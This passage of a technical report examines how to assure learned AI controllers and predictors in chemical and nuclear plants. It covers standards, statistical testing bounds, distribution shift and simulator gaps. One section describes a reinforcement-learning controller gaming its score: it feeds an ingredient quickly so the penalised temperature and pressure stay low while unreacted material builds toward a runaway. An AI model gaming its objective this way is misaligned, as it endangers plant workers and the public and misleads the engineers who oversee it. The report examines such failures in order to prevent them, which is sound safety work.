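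It is also hard to correct one fault in a learned model without affecting the rest of its behavior. In conventional software, engineers usually design the safeguards against different hazards so that they don't interfere with each other, and can test each one separately. Developers usually correct a learned model by retraining it with more data, which can change any of its responses. If they add examples of stuck vent valves, they can't assume that the model still handles a loss of cooling as well as it did before.

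Standard measures of test coverage are also less informative for neural networks. In ordinary code, tests that run every branch at least exercise each decision the programmer wrote. A typical neural network performs much the same sequence of arithmetic whatever the input, so a handful of tests can run every line of code and leave most of the model's behaviour untested.

TR 5469 suggests starting from the hazard analysis and checking the data against it. For a stuck vent valve, the developers would check:

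- that the data contains stuck vent valves at all;
- that the test data covers the reasonable variations, such as different temperatures and stages of the batch;
- that there are enough examples of each, and that they are diverse enough;
- that the model's answer stays the same when the readings vary in ways that should not matter.

This would reveal a gap like the one in the Louisville batch records, but not a hazard missing from the analysis. TR 5469 also warns that well-designed data does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

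### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI by its role, with "usage levels" from A1 to D, and by how well existing methods can deal with the technology. The level C example below comes from TR 5469, and the others are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | Part of the safety system, which can use the AI to make decisions automatically | A model that decides when to shut down a reactor |
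| **A2** | Part of the safety system, but with no automated decisions | A model that looks for faults in the protection system's sensors |
| **B1** | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A model that drafts shutdown logic |
| **B2** | Used only in development, for a function that can't make decisions automatically | A model that drafts a diagnostic display |
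| **C** | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| **D** | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model that forecasts electricity prices on a separate network |

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. In class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards in full. In class II, the standards cover only part of what is needed, but additional methods can make up the difference. For class III, TR 5469 states that no properties, methods or techniques known at the time of publication would reduce the risk sufficiently.

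According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III, while the software libraries that run them can be in class I. The most important decision is whether extra testing and analysis make up for what the standards don't cover, and it is left to the developer and whoever assesses the developer's work. If they agree that the extra work is enough, the model is in class II and can go ahead. If not, it is in class III and has no recognised route to carrying a safety function.

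The AI controller in the worked example is at level C, yet it made a rupture six times as likely, because the level depends on the AI's role and not on how much harm it could do. The lack of methods for class III also applies at level C. Putting an AI controller outside the safety function doesn't remove this problem, because the company still has to know what demands the AI will make on the protection system.

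TR 5469 also restricts learning in service. Levels A1 to C cover only models trained in advance, and only level D, where the AI cannot affect safety, leaves room for models that keep learning. The scheme therefore has no level for a control layer that can affect safety and keeps learning, as the one proposed for ADANES might.

Some uses look more promising. A model that warns operators of a possible runaway ten minutes early could prevent an accident even if engineers give it no credit in the safety calculation, provided that false warnings don't cause other problems. AI could also help in development, for example by drafting diagrams for TELEPERM XS. The toolchain would check the translation as it does for any other diagram, and engineers could take as long as they needed to review the diagram itself. They would still have to notice if it reflected a misunderstanding of the hazard.

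### The unfinished successor

TR 5469 describes methods and problems but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. Developers will have to use it together with existing functional safety standards.

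Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* records that the international committee registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. Part 3, which will give examples, reached the committee draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). ANSI's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the US catalogue entry, lists TR 5469 as the most recent edition.

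In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) thought it unlikely that AI-specific nuclear standards would be available in the near future, and recommended starting from existing ones. For an AI system that advises control room operators, the plant's owner would collect the standards on control rooms, software and the classification of safety systems, work out where AI doesn't fit them, and find ways to manage the remaining risk.

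### Making the safety case

A safety case sets out the evidence and explains why it is sufficient. It usually starts with a broad claim, breaks this down into narrower claims, and supports each of these with evidence. For the vessel in the worked example, the broad claim is that ruptures will occur no more than 5 times in a million years, as long as the plant makes certain products within certain limits. The narrower claims might be as follows:

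| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Upsets occur at most 0.1 times a year | Operating records, or the standard's assumed rate |
| The protection system fails on at most 0.005 of demands | Hardware calculations, test results and software development records |
| The relief valve fails on at most 0.01 of demands | Sizing calculations for the worst credible upset, and test results |
| No single cause is likely to defeat several of these safeguards | A common-cause analysis |

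An AI controller calls the first claim into question, and perhaps the last two as well. The company needs to estimate a new upset rate, recheck the size of the relief valve, and prove that the AI can't interfere with the protection system. Using AI in the protection system itself undermines the second claim. The hardware calculations are still valid, but the software development records don't provide the assurance they do for conventional code.

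The car industry already has a specification for the safety of AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers following it begin with the safety argument and the requirements for the AI, then turn to data and training. They base the requirements partly on a definition of the inputs that the model must handle. This order has an advantage for plants too, because a team that writes its safety case last will be tempted to claim whatever its existing tests support.

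### The missing number

In 2024 the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They concluded that it is difficult to trust AI components to perform a function with any level of integrity. They also thought that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance.

Engineers have neither a failure probability for a learned model nor an adequate substitute for one. They often lack a failure probability for conventional software too. IEC accepts that engineers can often assess systematic failures only qualitatively, and the checks on TELEPERM XS do not produce a failure probability for its code. But with conventional code, engineers can instead compare it with a specification, follow its logic and check its translation.

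More recent work has not solved the problem. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often AI agents take unsafe actions. The results could contribute to a safety analysis, but the framework is not a functional safety standard. A measured rate of unsafe actions applies only to conditions similar to those tested, and even under those conditions, proving that the rate is low may take an impractical number of tests.

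Another project would set numerical targets for AI in cars. China's standards administration has approved the start of work on an international standard, which Chinese and US experts will lead. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) quotes Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, as giving a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours of operation, which the standard would divide among the AI subsystems. But a target does not show how to prove that a system meets it. This limit is also ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures allowed for SIL 1, although the comparison is rough because Li may be counting failures that are not dangerous.

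The three regulators suggest that the assurance may have to come from the design of the whole system. Conventional equipment can limit what the AI can do, or an independent system can deal with the consequences when the AI fails. The company then has much less to prove about the AI. In the worked example, a protection system that failed on one demand in 1,000, the strict end of SIL 2, would allow one upset every two years. The company would still need evidence that the AI stays within that rate and causes no upset that the other equipment can't handle, but it would not have to show that the AI fails on fewer than one demand in 200.

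## How much testing and operating experience can prove

With a stronger protection system, the company in the worked example could tolerate one upset from its AI controller every two years. To show that the controller stays within this limit, the company could run it and count the upsets. For a safety function, engineers can create demands artificially and count the failures. Counting suits learned models because it doesn't require understanding how they work. But it can take a very long time, and the result holds only if the tests meet certain conditions.

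### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a safety function has an unknown probability p of failing on each demand. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of successes is unlikely. After n successes, an engineer can work out the value of p at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

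(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. If the true probability were higher, the function would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the tests.

| Claim about the failure probability | Demands needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 299 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Below 0.0001 | 29,956 |

These three values are the upper limits of SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, so each stricter level takes ten times as many tests as the one before. A test plan that allows for one failure needs 473 demands instead of 299 to support the first claim.

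The protection system in the original worked example could fail on at most 0.5% of demands, and showing this would take 598 successes. At one real demand every ten years, that would take nearly 6,000 years, so engineers have to create the demands themselves. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends this kind of statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4. Another part of the standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

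### Hours instead of demands

A controller works continuously, so engineers measure its failure rate per hour. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). After T hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/T.

| Running time without a dangerous failure | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
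| 840 hours | 0.0036 | 31 |
| One year | 0.00034 | 3 |
| About 34 years | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

The first row is the length of the Yokkaichi trial. Yokogawa published no count of failures, so assuming the trial had no dangerous ones is generous. Even on that assumption, a controller that failed dangerously an average of 31 times a year would have had a 5% chance of completing the trial without a dangerous failure.

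Thirty-one failures a year is an upper bound on the rates consistent with the evidence, not an estimate of the Yokkaichi controller's true rate. That rate could be below one a year, and the controller may be far safer than the operators it replaced, but 35 days is too short a time to tell.

The last row is the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets a company assume for an ordinary control system. The company with the stronger protection system has an easier task, because it can show a rate of no more than one upset every two years by running for six years without an upset, which is slow but possible.

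Several plants can also accumulate operating experience in parallel. Thirty-four identical columns with identical controllers would accumulate 34 years of experience in one year. But Yokogawa trains a controller for each process, so hours at the Fadhili gas plant can't simply be added to hours at Yokkaichi.

### What the calculation assumes

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses a plant safety function to set out the assumptions behind the simple calculation. The tests must be independent of each other and match real use, the system must stay the same, and someone must recognise every failure.

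It is easy to run many tests that are not independent. Suppose engineers take 30 accident scenarios and vary each one in 100 small ways to get 3,000 tests. If the AI tends to pass or fail all the variants of a scenario together, the 3,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure probability is then close to 0.1 instead of 0.001. Hours of steady operation have the same weakness, because conditions are much the same from one hour to the next.

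To match real use, the tests must include each kind of demand about as often as the plant produces it. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. In an example from Zhao, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its overall score would be about 87% if nine in ten questions were of the first kind, and about 59% if nine in ten were of the second. The same model can therefore be less reliable at one plant than at another because the mix of demands differs.

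Developers also test by looking for hard cases, so that they can find and fix faults. This is useful, but the number of faults fixed is a poor guide to reliability. In a study of nine IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

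If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles. Recording the type of each failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one scenario, an assessor has reached 95% confidence in the monitor when it fails for the first time. If the log records only that a failure occurred, enough further successes will restore the assessor's confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, that confidence may never recover, however many successes follow. The assessor may have no evidence that a good monitor would ever fail in that way, so a single such failure counts heavily against it. The less detailed log makes the monitor look better than it should. A plant should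 therefore record needless shutdowns and missed shutdowns separately.

For language models, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. The zero-failure bound fits this definition well. If an assistant handled 2,995 representative maintenance questions without failure, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 0.001 per question, and even at that rate it would have about a 90% chance of handling the next 100 correctly. It is hard to decide whether a partly right answer counts as a failure. Zhao also cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so the tests would have to cover the ways staff phrase their questions. Zhao proposes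 methods for these problems but describes validating them together as an open research task.

### What simulation adds

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. Running 29,956 ten-minute emergencies would take 208 days in real time but about two days on a simulator running 100 times faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible. They add that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each test was passed.

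For a chemical reactor, the greatest doubt is usually about the simulator's chemistry. Suppose 1% of real demands involve something the simulator leaves out. The simulated tests provide no information about those demands, and the AI might fail on all of them, so even a million successful runs could not show a failure probability below 0.01. Nobody can tell from the simulator whether the missing share is 1%, 10% or nothing. The sugar decomposition at Louisville would have been such an omission.

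Using the same simulator for training and testing makes this worse. A reinforcement-learning controller can come to depend on a quirk of the simulator, such as a valve that always moves instantly, and the tests won't expose the mistake because they share the quirk. Yokogawa's team reduced this risk by also checking its controller against live and historical plant data. Simulation is still very good for rejecting models that can't handle known hazards, including hazards too dangerous to stage on a real reactor.

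### When the model changes

These figures apply to one version of the system, and retraining can change any of a learned model's responses. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that earlier confirmation of an AI system's performance can quickly go out of date, and that retraining can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its new data.

The 840 hours at Yokkaichi, for example, count only towards the version that the plant replaced in April 2022, unless someone can show that the old and new versions behave alike. If a company retrains its AI every six months, no version accumulates more than six months of experience, so the upper bound never falls below about six dangerous failures a year, even after a decade of AI control.

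A language model bought from a vendor may change without anyone at the plant doing anything. Zhao counts the model's parameters, standing instructions, document search, filters and request routing as parts of the tested configuration, and the vendor could alter any of them overnight. Researchers have found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only a few months apart.

Change control therefore has to cover more than the model file. The plant needs to record the complete configuration it tested, stop the vendor from making updates without notice, and decide in advance which changes require new tests. The new tests should include fresh cases, because developers may have used the old ones to correct the model. Change control also has to cover the plant itself, because a new feedstock or a replaced valve can alter the operational profile even when the model stays the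 same.

### The 1993 arguments

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing could not establish the reliability that some computer systems need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in 10 billion hours, a standard typical of aircraft. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

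They also looked at whether engineers could test a program, fix each fault and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, six fixes brought a program's failure probability down to about 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same standard in about 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because real-time systems seldom qualify. An emergency shutdown function comes closer to qualifying, since demands on it may be years apart. But each test of a model that looks for early signs of a runaway could require simulating many minutes of readings.

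In the other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini considered more kinds of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that each ran into limits as the requirements became stricter. Combining them allowed stronger claims, but these could still fall short of the requirements by several orders of magnitude. In their 2011 review, they stood by this conclusion and noted that some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, which would take about 30 million successful tests to show by testing alone. The one proposed for the UK EPR, a newer reactor design, needed 1 in a billion, which would take about 3 billion.

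These arguments are decisive for such extreme requirements, but they do not rule out testing for most chemical plants, where SIL 4 is rare and a few thousand good tests would cover many safety functions. Littlewood and Strigini object to people citing their paper for a fixed limit of 0.0001 or 0.00001. They say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. Strigini (2025) adds that writing out the argument formally can expose an outlandish claim while showing that a more modest one might be provable. For learned models in plants, making the tests representative is often harder than running enough of them.

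### Using what engineers already know

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything engineers knew before testing started, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An engineer assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as test results come in. But few people can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on them when the tests produce no failures.

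Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less input. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. The method then uses the least favourable set of starting probabilities that fits this statement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived a formula for doing this with self-driving cars, and it works equally well for demands on a safety function.

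Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that it is exactly 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.001. After n successes, the first possibility has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9999^n and the second has a weight of 0.1 × 0.999^n. The second shrinks faster, and after 830 successes the first makes up 95% of the total. The zero-failure bound required 2,995 successes for the same claim. (The two kinds of 95% confidence are not the same thing. One limits the chance of a misleading test, and the other is a degree of belief.)

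The reduction in testing depends on the prior confidence. If the engineer is only 10% confident at the start, the same claim takes about 5,700 successes, nearly twice the zero-failure bound. No number of successes would support a claim better than 0.0001, because the engineer stated no prior confidence in one.

For conventional software, 90% confidence might come from careful verification and the record of similar products. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for a self-driving car it could come from simple conventional safety equipment that backs up the learned parts. The same approach would suit a chemical plant, but the confidence would then apply to the AI and its backup together, and would be much harder to justify for the AI alone.

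Starting probabilities chosen for convenience can also be too favourable. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many successes would justify about 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. If every failure probability is equally likely at the start, the answer is 4,602. Conservative assumptions consistent with that starting point raise it to between about 39,000 and 47,000. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 with the original assumption and between about 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative ones. They cite a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright, which showed that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix made no difference than to start counting again.

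The conservative method can also carry some evidence over to a retrained model. Suppose the old version passed 830 tests, as in the example above. If engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the formula in Zhao and colleagues requires about 240 further successes. At 80% confidence, it requires about 2,200, which is more than the old version needed. A general belief that retraining usually helps is therefore very weak evidence.

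### Testing rare events on purpose

Testers can save time by concentrating on the cases most likely to cause trouble. Suppose a stuck vent valve accounts for 1% of the demands on a shutdown model, and the model fails on 1% of those. In 3,000 representative tests, only about 30 would involve a stuck valve, and the model would probably pass them all. If the testers instead ran 1,500 tests with stuck valves, they would expect about 15 failures. They could then multiply the 1% failure rate by the 1% share of demands to estimate that stuck valves add about 0.0001 to the overall failure probability.

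Statisticians call this method importance sampling, and researchers already use it to test self-driving cars. The weights have to be right, though. If stuck valves actually make up 5% of demands, their contribution is five times the estimate. Plants have few records of rare faults, so these shares are often uncertain. A hazard that nobody has thought of gets no tests and a weight of zero, so this method can't reveal it.

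### Running the AI without letting it act

Engineers can also connect an AI system to live plant data and record what it would have done, while the existing equipment keeps controlling the plant. Because the readings come from the real plant, they include effects the simulator omits, such as sensor drift and changes in the weather. This method is fairly safe, as long as the connection can't disturb the existing equipment.

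Running an AI model alongside the existing protection system, without giving it control of the plant, works best for predictors, because engineers can compare each prediction with what happened next. For a shutdown model, it gives a good count of the needless shutdowns the model would have caused. It provides much less evidence about needed shutdowns the model would miss, since a plant may go ten years without an emergency that requires one. When such an emergency does come, the existing protection system will act and end it. Engineers can check whether the model would have acted earlier, but if it hadn't yet responded, they may never learn whether it would have done so in time.

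Controllers are even harder to judge, because each action changes what happens next. If the AI would have opened a valve and the operator left it closed, the later readings show only the results of the operator's choice. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem in cars. If a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Researchers can simulate the other choice, but the answer then depends on the simulator again.

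As a sensible intermediate step, the team at Yokkaichi had operators enter the controller's proposed valve positions by hand, which showed how the column responded to the AI's choices while a person could still refuse them. But operators later found the AI using the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they may well have refused some of those moves at the earlier stage. A controller acting alone can take the plant into conditions that never came up while people were approving its actions, so the failure-free hours needed to support a claim about it should count from the day it takes control.

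## How learned controllers and predictors fail in unforeseen conditions

Tests measure how often a learned model fails in the conditions they cover. Engineers need to know how failures arise so that they can choose the right conditions to test and recognise a failure early. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which its designers built it and showed that it works. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training or test data and the data it receives in use. Most failures of learned controllers and predictors involve such a shift, but some happen well inside the operating envelope.

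### Extrapolating past the data

Suppose a controller sets a reactor's coolant flow from a learned prediction of how much heat the reaction will give off. The reaction follows the Arrhenius law, the standard formula for how reaction rates depend on temperature:

rate = A × e^(−E/RT)

A is a constant, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, and E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the rate rises with temperature. If E is 80 kJ/mol, the reaction runs 2.3 times as fast at 70 °C as at 60 °C.

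The plant has records at 60, 70 and 80 °C, and the model is a quadratic curve through those three points. The table gives rates as multiples of the rate at 60 °C.

| Temperature | True rate | Predicted rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 °C | 1.53 | 1.47 | −4% |
| 75 °C | 3.47 | 3.54 | +2% |
| 90 °C | 10.9 | 9.4 | −13% |
| 100 °C | 22.1 | 15.2 | −31% |
| 110 °C | 43.3 | 22.5 | −48% |

An engineer who tested the model at 65 and 75 °C might well approve it. But at 110 °C the controller would supply about half the cooling the reactor needs, and the shortfall would be about 21 times the reaction's entire heat output at 60 °C. The heat left in the reactor would warm the contents further, and the prediction would get worse.

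A neural network can do worse than the quadratic. Many networks are built from piecewise-linear units, so their predictions far from the data continue in straight lines. Even a line that matched the true rate and slope at 80 °C would reach only 39% of the true rate at 110 °C.

The three records contained enough information to predict the rate at 110 °C correctly. If the engineer had plotted the logarithm of the rate against 1/T, the points would have fallen on a straight line that could be extended to 110 °C. Building known physics into a model therefore helps a great deal, but not with physics nobody knows about. Suppose a side reaction has an activation energy of 160 kJ/mol and gives off 1% as much heat as the main reaction at 70 °C, which would be hard to notice in the records. It would give off 19% as much at 110 °C and twice as much as the main reaction at 150 °C.

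The clearest sign of this kind of failure is a run of errors in the same direction, with the reactor always hotter than forecast. In a runaway, that sign may come too late. Staff can check for an earlier sign, a temperature above 80 °C, without waiting for a wrong forecast. The check is harder with 50 readings, because each can be within its usual range while the combination is new. For example, a high feed rate and a nearly closed coolant valve may each be normal, but not together.

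Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, measured how unfamiliar conditions affected a forecasting model on real equipment. The equipment was an electrically heated test loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. The model took 60 seconds of readings and forecast the next 10 seconds of 77 temperatures, pressures and flows. They trained it on normal operation, a power reduction and a simulated loss of electrical power, then ran it, without further training, on two new transients. The first used a loop with an added heat pipe, which gave heat another way out. The second used the original hardware but an unfamiliar schedule of power and flow.

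The average error was 2.91 on the training records and 7.06 on the new transients. It has no single unit because it averages over temperatures, pressures and flows. In 57% of the time windows, the error exceeded the researchers' warning level of 5. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the new conditions, since any model does better on its own training records, and the results varied widely between the two transients. Lim and colleagues warn that a model facing conditions it wasn't trained on can produce smooth forecasts that are physically wrong, which would look normal to an operator watching the trend on a screen.

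Fault diagnosis shows a similar pattern. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports tests of a model at speeds and loads absent from its training data. On one data set, the model identified faults with 100% accuracy in four new conditions and 54% in a fifth. The 91% average over the five conditions would hide the bad result. A step meant to adapt the model to the fifth condition lowered its accuracy there to 39%. The model performed well in conditions between those in its training data but badly in distant ones, especially at high speed or heavy load. If it misdiagnosed a cooling pump under heavy load, staff might replace the wrong part and lose the pump when they needed it most. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) investigates the same weakness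 on a real gearbox.

### Years of steady operation

A plant that records once a minute collects 525,600 sets of readings a year. Ten half-hour upsets would account for 300 of those sets, or about 0.06%. A fault detector that missed every upset would still be right more than 99.9% of the time, and training that aims only to reduce average error would do little to improve it.

Records of steady operation can also lead a model to confuse cause and effect. For example, the existing controller may open the coolant valve whenever the reactor warms up, so an open valve goes with a high temperature in the records. A model can fit those records well by treating the open valve as a sign of heat. If a company then uses the model for control, the model's predictions will favour closing the valve to lower the temperature. More years of the same records would not correct the mistake, because the same controller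 was operating the valve throughout.

Engineers can catch this before installation by changing one input at a time and checking that the prediction moves in the right direction. For example, the predicted temperature should fall when coolant flow rises. They can also report the model's errors during upsets (the 0.06%) separately from its errors during steady operation.

Better data would help with both problems. Staff can deliberately move a valve slightly so that the records show its effect independently of the old controller. But few owners would stage a serious upset, and new reactor types have little accident experience. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) therefore favours reproducing abnormal conditions in a virtual plant.

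### Where the simulator and the plant disagree

*Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator with the equipment it represents, a test rig with three water loops and up to 16 kW of electric heating. The simulator's predictions diverged further from the measurements as power rose. In the rig, water mixed unevenly in the heated chamber and heat escaped to the surroundings in ways the simulator left out. Staff are also least willing to experiment at high power, so a learned model depends most on simulated data there.

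The danger of such an error depends on its direction. Unmodelled heat losses make the real equipment cooler than simulated, which is fairly harmless. Uneven mixing is worse, because part of a vessel can be much hotter than the average. A controller trained in a simulator that assumes perfect mixing could hold the average temperature on target while material in a hot spot began to decompose.

The choice of events in a simulation matters as well as the physics. In this case the disturbances started at least 20 seconds apart, because nuclear operators change one control at a time. But faults can happen together, as when a power failure stops several pumps in the same second.

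To check a simulator, engineers can give it the valve and power settings from a past period and compare its output with what the plant did. If the gap widens towards the edge of the recorded conditions, the simulator may be even less accurate beyond them. Engineers can also retrain the simulator on real data. Almukhametov and colleagues did this with 30 five-minute recordings, and the retrained model tracked a steep power change absent from its training data. The result is encouraging but comes from a single test run. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes similar retraining for a stirred-tank reactor, because a policy learned from equations may be suboptimal on the real process. Retraining can correct a simulator's mistakes only in conditions the real plant has been through.

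### Wrong and stuck sensors

Learned models can cope quite well with a missing reading. Almukhametov and colleagues built software that marks whether a measurement is available for each temperature. In simulation, it used nearby readings to estimate the starting temperatures at five points without sensors, with average errors below 0.7 °C.

A stuck sensor keeps reporting a value, so it still looks available. Suppose a reactor's target temperature is 100 °C and the thermometer sticks at 95 °C while the contents keep warming. A conventional temperature controller would go on heating. A learned controller with 50 inputs might do better, because the pressure and the temperature of the returning coolant still reflect the rise. But it might do worse, because these readings always agree in training data from healthy sensors, so training doesn't determine which ones it should rely on when they conflict.

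A real sensor's readings fluctuate slightly, so a perfectly flat line is suspicious. Disagreement with a simple heat balance is another sign.

A model that keeps learning in service can hide a sensor fault. If a flow meter gradually starts to read low, the model adjusts to the false readings, and the mismatch between forecast and meter that would have exposed the fault disappears. Lim and colleagues warn that aggressive online learning can amplify sensor faults and make a model forget how the plant behaved in earlier conditions.

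### Fouling, ageing and burn-up

Some changes are too slow for anyone to notice from one shift to the next. For example, deposits build up on a cooling coil and reduce heat transfer. If they reduce it by 30%, the coil needs about 1.4 times the temperature difference to remove the same heat. The controller opens the coolant valve further, the reactor stays on target and the product is fine. But the valve is now almost fully open, which leaves little spare cooling for an upset. When one comes, a model that learned from a clean coil still predicts that opening the valve further will be enough.

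Catalysts lose activity with age, so the ingredients react more slowly and unreacted material can build up in the vessel. If the temperature then rises, that material can react all at once. In a pressurised-water reactor, operators gradually reduce the neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant to compensate for burned-up fuel. With less boron, the reactor's power responds more strongly to a change in coolant temperature. A controller trained on data from the first months after refuelling can therefore mispredict the reactor's response a year later.

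Alarms on individual readings are poor at detecting slow changes. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant for testing fault diagnosis. One of the simulated faults is a slow drift in reaction rates. The paper describes normal operation by the average and spread of each reading over 50 fault-free runs, and a drift can stay within that spread for a long time. Tracking the valve opening needed for a given production rate from month to month is more informative.

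Retraining on recent data keeps forecasts accurate but can hide the decline. Staff can still detect it by keeping a copy of the original model and tracking the gap between its forecasts and the readings.

Careful updating can still help. In Lim and colleagues' most successful arrangement, software trained replacement models in the background while language-model agents reviewed the options. Fixed rules allowed a replacement only if it improved the average error without making the worst errors worse. The average error on the new transients fell from 7.06 to 5.72, still above the warning level. The final models were also more accurate on the original records.

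### Scores that leave something out

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximise a score chosen by its designers. Suppose the controller manages the gradual feed of one ingredient into a batch reactor, and the score rewards production and penalises high temperature and pressure. The controller may then learn to feed the ingredient quickly while the vessel is cool. The reaction is slow at first, so temperature and pressure stay low while unreacted material accumulates. If the vessel later warms up, that material can react all at once, perhaps releasing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

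The designers may have left unreacted material out of the score because no sensor measures it. Staff can estimate it by comparing the amount fed in with the heat given off so far. A growing difference would reveal the problem before any alarm sounded.

Training a network to imitate a safe controller does not avoid the problem. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained networks to copy a conventional controller that helps a simulated pressurised-water reactor follow changes in electricity demand. The conventional controller plans 30 minutes ahead, looking for the best sequence of boron adjustments that respects a limit on axial offset, the difference in power between the top and bottom halves of the core as a share of the total. For 48 hours of operation, the conventional controller needs about six minutes of computing,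 while a network needs 20 seconds.

The networks were trained only to match the conventional controller's actions, and they did so with average differences below 1%. But in 1,000 simulated 48-hour runs, the four networks broke the axial offset limit in 2% to 8% of runs, while the conventional controller never broke it.

The network that most closely imitated the conventional controller differed from it by 0.68% on average and broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, while another network differed by 0.78% but broke it in only 2.2%. Even at the lower rate, a reactor running all year would break the limit about four times. Most of the violations were small, but they occurred without unfamiliar conditions, since the test demands came from the same random generator as the training demands.

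### Errors that build on themselves

Beja-Battais and colleagues detail one failure in which power had been rising until a last-minute change, about 15 hours into the run, required it to fall quickly. The network let the axial offset drift past its limit, while the conventional controller kept it within the limit.

Each control action changes the state the next one starts from. If the new state is slightly less like the training data, the next action is likely to be slightly worse.

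Errors build up in the same way in forecasting models when each forecast becomes the input for the next. In simulated tests by Almukhametov and colleagues, the average error at points with sensors grew from 0.17 °C after 10 seconds to 1.2 °C after a minute and 3.7 °C after five minutes. Training had covered stretches of about one minute. An early version adapted to the real rig did worse. Its error was low in training, when it received the correct values at every step, but it became unstable when it ran on its own output, and its error on fresh data was ten times its training error. A test that corrects the model at every step would therefore miss the problem.

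One remedy is to let the learned controller run the simulator, record what the conventional controller would have done in each state reached, and add those examples to the training data. Beja-Battais and colleagues added 100 such two-day runs for each network, after which the failure rates were still 2% to 8%.

In a real plant, the first sign of failure might be that the controller makes larger or more frequent adjustments to correct its earlier ones. Each adjustment may look reasonable by itself while the plant moves towards conditions outside the training data.

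### A language model that moves control rods

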